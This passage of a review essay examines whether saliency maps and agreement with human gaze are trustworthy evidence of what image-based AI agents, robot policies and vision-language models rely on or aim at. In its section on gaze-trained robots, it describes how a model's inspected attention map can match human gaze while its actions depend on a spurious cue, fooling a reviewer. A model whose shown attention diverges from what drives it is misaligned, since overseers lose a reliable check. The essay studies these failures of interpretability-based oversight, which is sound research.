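Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test because they changed when the layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every layer was random. Integrated gradients, which multiplies gradients by pixel values, fell in between. The signs in its map were scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, because multiplying by the image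 puts the bird into the map regardless of what the network has learned.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the training set but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a reviewer could easily have accepted that map as an explanation. They compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar.

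This is a particular problem for comparisons with gaze, because edges and contrast also attract human eyes. A map that mostly traces edges could partly agree with gaze without containing any information about the agent. Guo and colleagues in effect ran a rough version of the first test when they included untrained networks. Training nearly doubled the agreement with human gaze, so their maps did reflect learning, but the untrained networks had already reached more than half of the final level of agreement.

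*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes some of the failures. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both produced different maps for trained and random networks. Guided backpropagation may have failed the earlier test partly because the images had only one thing to highlight. This makes the test less useful for rejecting a method, and passing it was only ever a minimum requirement.

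Huber and colleagues ran the randomization test on Atari agents trained with DQN, using 1,000 frames from each of four games. They tested the perturbation map of Greydanus and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues also used. The map changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer most directly affects the choice of action, because the map's formula adds up changes in the scores of all the actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action, the map depended much more on the output layer. Guo and colleagues studied mainly PPO agents, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that their maps are better at showing what the network responds to than what decides its action.

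Huber and colleagues also tested whether the pixels that a map ranks highest drive the decision. They hid the whole frame, then restored it a little at a time, starting with the highest-ranked pixels. With a good map, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. The Greydanus map beat a random ranking in all four games when black pixels hid the frame, but did slightly or clearly worse than a random ranking in three of them when random noise hid it. The results varied a lot between frames, but whether a map is judged faithful evidently depends on how the tester hides the image.

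Recent tests have the same difficulty. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the randomization test on a transformer designed to be interpretable, and its maps changed considerably, as they should. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, tested maps of π0.5, a widely studied VLA. They made their own map by blurring random sets of image patches 100 times and recording how far the predicted action moved. They then altered irrelevant parts of the scene in 1,000 episodes and checked whether each map changed most when the action changed most. Attention scores were still informative, with a correlation of 0.49 to 0.64, compared with 0.64 to 0.78 for the blurring map. The test favors the blurring map, because that map is also built from changes in the action.

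*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because tests of it rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

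### A robot that matches gaze and acts on something else

In Pani and Yang's gaze-trained VLA, an attention map can match human gaze closely without showing what drives the robot's actions. The gaze loss applies to the attention from the instruction's query to the image patches in the last vision-language layer. The robot's movements come from separate action tokens. The loss does not apply to their queries, which can attend to all the earlier tokens, including every image patch.

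Suppose a robot has to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate, and a sticker on the table was always next to the bowl during training. The weights below are made up.

| | Bowl | Plate | Sticker | Bare table | KL from human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | |
| Instruction's query (the trained map) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Action tokens | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.96 |

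Suppose for simplicity that each patch has a value of +1 if it pulls the gripper right, −1 if it pulls left, and 0 if it does neither. In training, the bowl and sticker were both on the right, so the action tokens received 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 and the gripper correctly moved right. If someone then moves the sticker to the left, the action tokens receive 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70, and the gripper moves away from the bowl. The trained map still matches human gaze almost perfectly, and a reviewer who saw only that map would find nothing wrong.

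Some evidence suggests that VLAs have this kind of separation. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) blocked particular links in π0.5, a successor to the model that Pani and Yang mainly used. Blocking the action tokens' access to the instruction barely changed the success rate in three of the four parts of LIBERO, but lowered it from 93.5 to 39.0 percent in the other. Blocking their access to the image lowered it to between 0 and 4 percent in all four. The actions thus depended heavily on the action tokens' own attention to the image, which Pani and Yang's loss doesn't train directly.

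However, the trained link probably does affect what the model does. Blocking the links between the instruction and the image also lowered success, to 77 percent in the spatial tasks and to zero in another part. OpenVLA, the second model that Pani and Yang trained, depended much more on the instruction and failed every task when its action tokens couldn't attend to it. Shi and colleagues didn't test a gaze-trained model, so their results show only that the separation is possible.

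Pani and Yang chose the last layer, arguing that the action tokens use the features it produces. But according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the part of π0.5 that produces actions takes in language through joint self-attention, in which all the tokens attend to one another within the same layer. In such a design, information that the instruction tokens gather from the image in the last layer arrives too late for the action tokens to use. The loss could then affect the actions only indirectly, through changes to weights and features that the action tokens also use. Training could even lower the loss partly by changing how the model summarizes the instruction, which need not affect the actions.

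Even the action tokens' own attention would be an imperfect guide, because by the later layers a patch's token holds information from elsewhere in the image. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied how such models determine which of two coloured squares is on the left. Swapping only the two squares' tokens did not reliably reverse the answer, but also swapping the tokens of the background strips around the squares did. Attention to a bare patch of table may therefore supply information about the bowl, and attention to the bowl may supply information about the sticker.

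The gaze loss clearly affected the robot's actions somehow, since it raised success, and a version trained to spread its attention evenly over the image did much worse than the ordinary model. But these results are evidence about the training, and they don't show that the map describes what the robot uses in a particular scene.

### Why training on a map weakens it as evidence

Guo and colleagues did not train their agents to match human gaze, so any agreement beyond that of an untrained network was a finding. Pani and Yang trained their model with a loss that penalized disagreement with human gaze. They report a large rise in agreement, but they measured it on the attention map that the loss had trained. The rise shows that the optimization worked, but it is much weaker evidence about what the robot relies on.

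A hypothetical example shows how much gaze training can weaken the evidence from a matching map. Suppose half of all agents rely on the right regions. Without gaze training, 80 percent of these agents have a matching map, compared with 20 percent of the others, so a match raises the chance that an agent relies on the right regions from 50 to 80 percent. Now suppose gaze training produces a match in 98 percent of the agents that rely on the right regions and 90 percent of those that don't. A match then raises the chance only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90), or 52 percent. A mismatch still lowers it to 17 percent, close to the 20 percent without gaze training.

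Gaze training may also increase the share of agents that rely on the right regions, which should give us more confidence in all of them. But that confidence has to come from how the agents behave, because nearly all of their maps will match human gaze. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a model's maps can change while its predictions stay the same. Even a designer who doesn't intend to mislead can therefore make an agent's maps look more human without changing how it acts.

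### Two replies

Defenders of gaze comparisons can train one kind of map to match gaze and then measure agreement using another kind. For instance, after training attention weights, they could blur parts of the image, record how much the action changes, and compare the resulting map with gaze. In the sticker example, this would probably reveal the problem, because blurring the sticker would change the movement. If the second map did agree with gaze, that would again be somewhat informative, because the agent wasn't trained directly to produce that agreement.

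But researchers also need evidence that the second map is faithful, and Huber and colleagues' results show that they can't assume it is. The two maps also come from the same network and image, so they may share errors, such as a tendency to highlight edges. If the maps disagree, a researcher still has to find out which one is wrong. Even a faithful second map would show only that the agent uses the regions people look at, not how it uses them.

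A researcher can learn more by changing the input, as Atrey and colleagues did, and checking whether the behaviour changes as the map suggests. Moving the sticker, for example, tests whether the robot relies on it, even if no map marked it. Beylier and colleagues confirmed their reading of the Breakout maps by recolouring the bricks.

Interventions can also mislead. If a car brakes when it detects either a pedestrian or the dashboard light, covering one changes nothing while the other is visible. A researcher who covers them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that reading a heatmap as an explanation assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, but in this example they don't. An intervention can also alter more than the researcher intended. For example, moving an enemy closer to the player may block an escape route.

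Zhang, Xu and colleagues' method is also too slow to monitor a robot as it works. It takes about 5.2 seconds per decision, while the robot makes each decision in 0.08 seconds, so the method can only be used to check recordings. Editing the scene itself is easy in ToyBox but much harder on a real road. Each experiment also tests only one interpretation of a map, and only in the situations that researchers thought to try.

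Gaze can help with that last problem by suggesting what to change, much as human labels helped expose the coloured squares in Bang and colleagues' experiment.

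## Does human gaze itself improve generalization?

Researchers can test whether training on human gaze makes an agent act better in new situations, even if its attention map isn't faithful. Several gaze methods have raised scores, but the information about where the human looked may not be the reason. A gaze loss also gives the network a second goal, which makes the training examples harder to fit exactly, and this alone can improve performance on new examples. This kind of constraint is called regularization, and dropout is a common form of it.

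To separate the two effects, researchers can train another agent in the same way on targets that carry no information about the scene. Random targets keep the extra loss but nothing else about human gaze. A uniform target gives every part of the image equal weight, and a central target favours the middle. Shuffled gaze, taken from people who were looking at other images, is usually the fairest control because it keeps the sharpness and general habits of human gaze and removes only its connection with the image.

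If A is accuracy in the new situations, the gain from gaze training splits into two parts:

A(human) − A(none) = [A(meaningless) − A(none)] + [A(human) − A(meaningless)].

Comparing meaningless gaze with no gaze measures the effect of having any attention target at all, while comparing human gaze with meaningless gaze measures the effect of what the human looked at. If the first effect accounts for the whole gain, the human gaze data was unnecessary. The second comparison can mislead because meaningless gaze may badly harm the agent, which makes human gaze look valuable by comparison. Human gaze should therefore outperform both meaningless gaze and no gaze.

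Pani and Yang trained a robot policy with uniform attention as its target, and it did much worse than a policy with no attention target. GABRIL's main comparison included a method without gaze, but none with meaningless gaze. The best-known experiment with such controls used models that answer questions about pictures.

### Random targets that worked as well as human ones

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about a photograph, but it can often score well while barely using the photograph. If "tennis" is the usual answer to questions about sport, a model that always gives it will often be right. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this by making different answers common in training and in the test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train models to rely on the image regions that people consider relevant, and raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 percentage points.

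*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated both methods without the human information. HINT normally uses maps from people who sharpened parts of a blurred picture with a mouse to answer a question, so the maps record deliberate choices instead of gaze. It ranks the regions of a picture by how strongly the correct answer's score responds to each one, and penalizes the model when this ranking differs from the human map's. One control inverted the human maps, so that the model learned to rely on what people had ignored. Two others gave the regions random importance, fixed in one and redrawn on every pass through the data in the other.

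| Training target | VQA-CP, training accuracy | VQA-CP, test accuracy | Accuracy when common answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Inverted human maps | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |

HINT's test accuracy rose by 8.1 points with human maps and by 8.0 points with random numbers. SCR, which takes its human information from written explanations, scored 49.1 percent with those explanations and 49.1 to 49.2 percent with meaningless substitutes. None of the differences between human and meaningless targets was statistically significant. The HINT models trained on human maps and those trained on meaningless maps were both right or both wrong on about 90 percent of the questions.

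The other columns suggest why. Every target made the model fit its training data at least 10 points worse. Shrestha and colleagues think that this disrupts the model's memory of which answers are common, which helps when the common answers change and hurts when they don't. To test this, they dropped the attention targets and added a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether it is right or wrong. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the model's score for it, the loss is

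−a ln p − (1 − a) ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p).

With the penalty, the training loss is lowest when the predicted score p is half the target score a, so even when a model is certain of an answer, the best score to give it is one half. The penalty does not depend on the image. Yet applying it to 1 percent of the dataset raised test accuracy to 48.9 percent, slightly more than HINT achieved with human attention maps.

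The human maps did have some effect. With them, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions 30 percent of the time, more often than with meaningless maps. When the common answers stayed the same, HINT lost 1 to 2 points less with human maps than with the substitutes. But SCR did just as well in that case with random targets as with human ones, and the human information helped neither method on the test they were designed for.

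### When the relevant object is missing

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that these experiments gave human guidance little chance to work. Instead of pixels, the models receive a description of each object detected by a separate program, which makes many errors. If the program mistakes a cow for a horse, directing the model to that object can't teach the model to answer "cow". In GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about photographs, the program correctly described all the relevant objects for only 30 percent of the training questions.

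The researchers corrected these descriptions in training and then tested the models on questions with complete inputs. One method, AttAlign, pushes attention weights towards the relevant objects, much as Pani and Yang's loss pushes them towards gaze. On a test with changed answers, it lowered accuracy from 43.2 to 42.3 percent under the usual conditions but raised it from 62.5 to 66.2 percent under the corrected ones. VisFIS, which combines several losses of this kind, gained 0.9 points under the usual conditions and 6.3 under the corrected ones.

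Ying, Hase and Bansal also tried random targets in *VisFIS* (2022). On a dataset of computer-generated scenes, their method raised accuracy under distribution shift by 4.7 points over the best model trained without relevance information. The improvement disappeared with random targets, so Shrestha and colleagues' finding doesn't hold for every method and dataset.

However, the relevance information in these successful experiments was close to an answer key, because the datasets record which objects each question refers to. When Reich and Schultz used human attention maps of the kind HINT uses, they found no consistent benefit. They blame the dataset, which labels only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and has vaguer questions. That may be right, but it means their reply is better evidence for using accurate labels than for using human attention.

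The tests may also be too easy to pass without using the picture. A second paper by Reich and Schultz, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), examined a standard model's answers on VQA-CP. The model answered 36 percent of the questions correctly without properly relying on the relevant objects, and only 14 percent correctly while relying on them. Reich and Schultz then built a test in which the question stays the same while the relevant object changes, for example from a cat to a dog. A model of the same design scored 16 percent on this test, and 64 percent after training with corrected object descriptions. That training used no attention target, so better inputs were enough to make the model use the picture.

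### X-rays on which accuracy and attention came apart

If gaze training works by directing a network to the right places, the networks that generalize best should also have the most human-like attention. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using marked regions instead of gaze. They began with an artificial task in which networks had to tell one cross from two. The position of a small box indicated the right answer during training but the wrong answer in the test. Ordinary networks learned to use the box and got the test almost entirely wrong. Most methods that directed networks to the crosses reduced this reliance, and the networks with better attention also generalized better.

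The relation did not hold for chest X-rays. One task was to detect pneumonia in images taken from the front or the back. In training, 90 percent of the images with pneumonia came from one direction, and in the test, 90 percent came from the other. Boxes on the images marked the signs of disease. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means something is misleading the network.

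Two of their methods used the boxes in different ways. GradMask penalizes large gradients outside the marked region. ActDiff compares the network's internal features o for the original image x with those for a copy in which the pixels outside the region are scrambled:

L = L_class + λ‖o(x_scrambled) − o(x)‖.

Here L_class is the ordinary classification loss. To measure attention, the researchers took as many of the most salient pixels as the marked region contained. They then divided the overlap between these pixels and the region by the total area the two covered.

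| Training for pneumonia | AUC under shift | Overlap with marked region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |

ActDiff improved performance the most, yet its overlap with the marked regions fell slightly. When measured with two other saliency methods, the overlap fell by at least half. GradMask raised the overlap, but its AUC for detecting pneumonia in the test was 0.49, no better than guessing. That was still far above 0.20, so GradMask had evidently weakened the misleading cue.

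A likely reason is that the direction of the X-ray changes how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, so a network can rely entirely on the marked region and still pick up the confounder there. Low overlap could also mean that the saliency maps weren't faithful, but three methods all indicated that ActDiff had not made attention more human-like.

Another task was to detect enlarged hearts in images from two hospitals, with the hospital as the confounder. The hospitals' images differed most near the edges, so the researchers used a circular mask that covered the centre. ActDiff raised AUC from 0.70 to 0.73 and overlap from 0.40 to 0.62, and GradMask did about as well. Training on images with scrambled edges gave the highest AUC, 0.77, but an overlap of only 0.38. No expert had marked these images, so a central circle can be enough when the confounder is near the edge.

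These methods can also hurt performance when there is no confounder to remove. When the direction of the X-ray was no longer correlated with pneumonia, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.60. Viviano and colleagues used small datasets and extreme shifts, so the numbers may not carry over to ordinary medical use. But the experiments show that making a network's attention look more human is neither necessary nor sufficient for better generalization.

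### Robots that needed the right target

The best evidence that the content of human gaze matters comes from robots. For GazeAct, Pani and colleagues recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks by 20 operators, who controlled a robot while watching its camera images on a screen with an eye tracker. Operators saw the image from one camera at a time, so the researchers calculated where the point an operator was looking at would appear in the other cameras' images. They then trained the VLA π0.5 with the same kind of loss Pani and Yang had used.

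Their tests covered 18 tasks, with 100 attempts per task and policy. Gaze training raised average success from 48.1 to 58.6 percent. Half the attempts used familiar arrangements, and the other half had changes such as moved objects or new distractors. Success rose from 55.8 to 66.8 percent in the familiar arrangements and from 40.3 to 50.3 percent in the changed ones. The changes therefore lowered success by 15.5 points for the ordinary policy and 16.5 points for the gaze-trained policy. Gaze training made the robot better at the tasks in general, but didn't make it less sensitive to change.

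On six of the tasks, the researchers also compared different attention targets.

| Attention target | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
| None | 59.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Uniform | 49.5% |

The meaningless targets lowered the robot's success on average, whereas in VQA they had helped as much as human maps, so adding an attention loss is apparently not enough to improve this robot. Recorded gaze also beat every alternative on each of the six tasks. Its average lead over predicted gaze would arise by chance about one time in sixty if the two policies were equally good. However, that calculation accounts only for luck in the robot's attempts, not in training, and the researchers don't report training any policy more than once.

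Predicted gaze produced 7.7 points of the 14-point gain. About half the benefit may therefore come from knowing where people generally look, and the rest from knowing where the operator was looking at each moment. But the predictor was an off-the-shelf model designed for first-person video, so its mistakes on robot images may explain part of the gap between predicted and actual gaze.

The experiments lack a control with shuffled gaze, taken from other demonstrations of the same task. This would be a stricter test than uniform or central targets, which unsurprisingly did harm because they pull attention away from the small objects the robot has to handle. Shuffled gaze would often mark roughly the right places but at the wrong times. If it worked as well as the correct gaze, the policy would need only a rough idea of where the useful objects usually are. The recorded targets were already somewhat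 imprecise. In a check on five tasks, the calculation for the robot's wrist cameras failed in about a quarter of cases, and the researchers used a central target for those.

These results also differ from Ishida and colleagues' finding that using gaze from remote operators greatly reduced a robot policy's performance. Ishida and colleagues obscured the parts of the image away from the predicted gaze point, while the GazeAct policy always received the whole image and its training only weakly encouraged it to follow gaze. This difference in method seems a more likely explanation than a difference between the operators, but neither study tested it.

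### Fixations from the wrong picture

In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested shuffled gaze on vision-language models. They recorded the gaze of 58 people reading charts, counting objects and searching crowded pictures, in 7,109 trials. The models do these tasks by reasoning in writing and tying their steps to points in the image. Gaze agreement here compares those points with human fixations, so it doesn't measure the models' internal attention. It is scored in bits per fixation, where 1 means that the model's points make the human fixations twice as probable, on average, as a uniform guess does. Comparing two halves of the human data gives a score of 1.97.

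To create training examples, the researchers gave a large model the image, the question and a list of fixations, and had it write out the reasoning. They discarded examples with wrong answers or other faults, and trained a smaller model to imitate the rest. They then trained most versions further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and, to a lesser extent, the right format, but did not reward matching gaze.

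| Training examples | Accuracy after imitation | Agreement after imitation | Accuracy after reinforcement | Agreement after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | | |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Gaze as a flexible guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

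In the shuffled version, the large model had to explain fixations that someone had made on a different picture. The resulting training examples led to the same average accuracy as those with the correct fixations, even though the correct fixations raised agreement from almost zero to 1.04. Scores differed slightly by task, and the correct fixations gave a score 1.7 points higher in counting and 1.7 points lower in search.

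The model trained on every fixation also scored about 8 points below the one trained without gaze, but human gaze may not explain the whole gap, because the large model wrote the examples for every fixation in three stages and those without gaze in one. The version with selected fixations is a better comparison because it also used three stages, and it was 6.9 points more accurate than the version with every fixation. Sarch and colleagues found that models trained to explain every fixation kept re-examining places and often got stuck in loops. People may look back because they have forgotten something, but a model has less need to if its earlier reasoning is still in its context.

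Gaze worked best when the large model could ignore human fixations and add its own. This version was 1.1 points more accurate than the one without gaze, mainly because it did better at visual search. The researchers didn't test this version with shuffled gaze, so even this small gain may not come from where people looked. After reinforcement learning, the two versions were equally accurate.

Reward alone also raised gaze agreement, from 0.71 to 0.99 in the model without gaze data, close to the 1.03 of the model trained on every fixation. When a question can be answered only from certain parts of an image, a model that learns to answer it will tend to use the parts that people look at. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in Atari agents, which came to match human gaze while learning from the game score. Agreement can therefore result from competence, so a correlation between the two doesn't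 show that copying gaze would make a model more competent.

Gaze guidance left one lasting improvement: the model gave better evidence for its answers, though the answers were not correct more often. After reinforcement learning, the share of the flexible version's claims that were both supported by the image and tied to the right place was 4.4 points higher. A language model rated the claims, and its ratings mostly agreed with those of two people.

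### Small gains on charts, and none on photographs

*ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2025) trained four vision-language models on yes-or-no questions about charts, with and without a loss that trains the model's attention to be closer to recorded human gaze. The loss raised accuracy by 1.2, 1.5 and 2.6 percentage points in three models. It made almost no difference (0.2 points) in the fourth, ChartGemma, perhaps because that model had already been trained on more than 120,000 charts. The largest gain amounts to about 24 more correct answers on the 922 held-out questions.

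The advantage was larger with less training data. In the model that gained most, it was 3.9 points with a quarter of the data and 2.6 with all of it. This would make sense if gaze provides information that a model could otherwise get from more examples. But regularization also tends to help most when data are scarce, and the researchers didn't train a model on meaningless gaze for comparison, so the pattern fits both explanations.

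Masking the regions of the chart that people had looked at removed the gaze-trained model's advantage. It scored 59.9 percent and the ordinary model 60.1, which suggests that the advantage came from those regions. Masking everything else also reduced the advantage, from 2.6 points to 0.9, so the gaze-trained model wasn't simply better at ignoring the rest of the chart.

Closer agreement with human gaze didn't always improve accuracy. Doubling the width of the blur around each fixation raised one model's correlation with gaze from 0.39 to 0.49, but lowered its accuracy from 63.8 to 61.5 percent, below the 62.6 percent it reached when trained without gaze. Salamatian and colleagues explain that a wide blur marks so much of the chart as relevant that the model no longer learns which part to use. Of the four forms of the loss they tried, only the one they adopted clearly beat training without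 gaze.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* comes closer to a direct test of generalization. Its vision transformer became more human-like than a control trained on shuffled fixations, but it was no more accurate than before on ordinary photographs, on versions with distortions such as fog and noise, or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. The ObjectNet results were 89 times as probable if accuracy had stayed the same as if it had changed, and the evidence for no change was even stronger on the other two tests.

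The training method made this outcome likely, though. One part of the loss rewarded agreement with human attention, while another penalized the network if its final features differed from those of the original. The part of the network that turns features into answers stayed fixed, so if the features hardly changed, the answers could hardly improve or worsen. The study therefore shows that a network's attention can become more human-like without affecting its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that human attention couldn't help a network whose training let its answers change.

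The study also used people's mouse movements over photographs as a substitute for gaze. The same approach failed on an older convolutional network, whose accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 percent while its attention became less human-like.

### What could reconcile these results

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the kind of mistake that gaze has to prevent. In VQA-CP, the shortcut lies in the questions and in how common each answer is, not in the picture. Pointing to the right region is therefore not an especially good way to remove it, and anything that disrupts memorization will help. But a robot that has to pick up a cup among other objects needs to find the cup, and a target that marks the wrong place makes that harder.

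Some confounders are in a different part of the image from what matters, such as the brake light, the box in the corner and the symbols that Banayeeanzade and colleagues printed on Atari frames. Human gaze should help with these because people mostly look elsewhere. But any mask that happens to leave out the confounder, like the circle in the heart experiment, could work just as well. Human gaze is most useful when nobody knows in advance where the confounder is, and least useful when the confounder is spread over the whole image, like the direction of an X-ray.

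The strength of the loss probably matters as well. HINT lowered training accuracy by about 10 points, which suggests that it disrupted learning whatever its target was. The GazeAct policy did best with a very weak loss. With a loss ten times stronger, recorded gaze gave 58.0 percent success, slightly less than no gaze. A weak loss mainly affects which cue the network uses when several fit the demonstrations about equally well, so it matters which cue the target favours. A strong loss can change how well the network fits the demonstrations, so even a meaningless target may help or hurt. This would explain the contrast between VQA and robots, but none of these studies varied the target and the strength together.

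The studies also differ in how much other information the models could learn from. GazeAct's policies learned only by imitation, from 300 demonstrations of each task. ChartGemma had already been trained extensively on charts, and Sarch and colleagues' models had more than 100,000 further questions for reinforcement learning. Gaze helped the robots most and made little or no difference to the other models' accuracy. If gaze mainly replaces missing examples, a designer should compare the cost of eye tracking with the cost of collecting more demonstrations, which none of these studies did.

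A more decisive experiment would train some robot policies on correct gaze and others on gaze shuffled between demonstrations of the same task, tuning the loss strength separately for each group. Researchers could place a confounder, such as a sticker, beside the target object in every demonstration, then move the sticker for the test. If only the policies trained on correct gaze still reached for the object, regularization could not explain the difference.

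## Does looking at the same things mean pursuing the same goal?

A robot policy that has learned to find the bowl on a cluttered table may still do the wrong thing with it. Gaze comparisons mostly test whether an agent uses the right parts of an image, but a safety reviewer also wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve. People's goals largely determine where they look, but it doesn't follow that an agent whose attention map matches human gaze probably shares those goals.

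### Inferring a person's task from their gaze

The classic evidence for the premise comes from Alfred Yarbus, whose 1967 book describes eye movements over Ilya Repin's painting *The Unexpected Visitor*. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* lists questions he asked, such as how old the people were, how well off the family was, and how long the visitor had been away. What the viewer looked at depended on the question. According to *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, Yarbus tested only one person, who looked at the painting for three minutes per task, but a later replication used 17 observers.

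Yarbus showed that gaze depends on the goal. Inferring the goal from gaze is harder, because different goals can lead to similar gaze. In 2012, Greene, Liu and Wolfe tried to do this with people who viewed photographs for ten seconds each. The viewers had to memorize the picture, judge which decade it came from, or assess the wealth or the social context of the people in it. From features such as the number and length of fixations, a program identified the task 25.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021) includes this result in a list of earlier attempts.

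In *Defending Yarbus*, Borji and Itti (2014) reanalysed the same recordings with a different program and reached 34.1 percent accuracy. They also showed 15 scenes, including Yarbus's, to 21 people with his seven questions. They identified the question 24.2 percent of the time, against 14.3 percent by chance. Neither result is likely to be luck, but the program was still wrong most of the time. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark reached 59.6 percent on Greene's recordings with a model based on clusters of fixations.

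Other researchers chose tasks that differ more. In *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements* (2013), Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues had 12 people either search photographs for a small letter or memorize them, and told the two tasks apart from their eye movements in 80 to 83 percent of trials. *Classification of Visual and Linguistic Tasks using Eye-movement Features* (Coco and Keller, 2014) compared searching a scene, naming objects in it, and describing one of them aloud.

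Accuracies are hard to compare when the number of tasks varies. A likelihood ratio avoids this. It states how many times as probable a piece of evidence is under one goal as under another, so a ratio of 1 means that the evidence can't help us choose between them. If a program picks the right one of k tasks with probability a, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other tasks, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of

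a / [(1 − a) / (k − 1)].

For Borji and Itti's reanalysis, this is 0.341 / (0.659 / 3), or about 1.6.

| Recordings and analysis | Tasks | Chance | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues | 4 | 25% | 25.9% | 1.05 |
| Greene's data, Borji and Itti | 4 | 25% | 34.1% | 1.6 |
| Greene's data, Haji-Abolhassani and Clark | 4 | 25% | 59.6% | 4.4 |
| Yarbus's questions, Borji and Itti | 7 | 14.3% | 24.2% | 1.9 |
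| Henderson and colleagues, search or memorize | 2 | 50% | 80–83% | 4–5 |
| Coco and Keller | 3 | 33% | 84% | 10.5 |

Human gaze therefore carries information about goals, but how much depends on which goals we compare. Coco and Keller suggest that Greene's tasks were too similar to produce distinct eye movements, since all of them required only visual processing, whereas two of Coco and Keller's tasks also involved language. This is discouraging for telling a good goal from a subtly wrong one, because pursuing either will often require similar information.

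Much of the useful information also came from timing. Henderson and colleagues used only the number and length of fixations and the size of the jumps between them, not the location of gaze. In Coco and Keller's experiment, the delay before the first eye movement was enough to identify object naming with up to 79 percent accuracy. A gaze heatmap keeps almost none of this information, and an agent that processes a whole frame at once has no equivalent.

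### When the goal is in the prompt

Vision-language models can also change where they look to suit a task. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested two of them, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, on 4,887 photographs. Zhang asked each model to point out where it would look under two prompts, one to search for an object, such as a bottle, and the other to view the picture for a later memory test. Zhang collected 20 answers to each prompt, kept up to five points from each answer, and blurred the points into a map. Ten people had searched the same pictures, and another ten had viewed them freely before a memory test.

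When the object was in the picture, Gemma's search map had an average correlation of 0.70 with the fixations of people searching and 0.16 with those of people viewing freely. But a model can get that result just by locating the object. Pictures without the object are a better test because the model has to predict where it might be.

| Model and instruction, object absent | Correlation with human search | Correlation with human free viewing |
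|---|---|---|
| Gemma, search | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, free viewing | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen, search | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, free viewing | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Both models matched people better when the instructions matched, although Zhang trained neither on gaze. From the published statistics, we can estimate how well a model's map would reveal its goal. If the differences between pictures follow a bell curve, Gemma's search map was closer to human search than to human free viewing in about 76 percent of pictures, and its free-viewing map was closer to human search in about 23 percent. A map closer to human search is therefore about 3.3 times as likely under the search instruction as under the free-viewing one, a ratio similar to the better results for people.

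But this shows only that the models are sensitive to an assigned task, not that a map can reveal a goal nobody knows. Zhang wrote the goal into the prompt, and the maps come from the models' answers to a question about where they would look. A model that understood the question could answer it equally well whatever other goals it had. Zhang also had human gaze data for both possible goals. A reviewer of a game-playing agent usually has gaze data only from people trying to win, so the reviewer can't tell where someone would look while trying to do something else.

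Zhang also made maps from the models' attention weights. These matched human fixations less closely, but the match was still better when the model and the person had the same goal. This evidence is closer to the models' internal processing, but the search map used attention from the word naming the object, while the free-viewing map used attention from the word "remember" in a different set of layers. Zhang had chosen the layers for their agreement with human gaze on 54 other pictures. The two maps would therefore probably have differed somewhat even if the goal had little effect on the rest of the model. Zhou and colleagues' test with red and yellow bowls has the same basic limit, because the researchers chose the goal in both studies.

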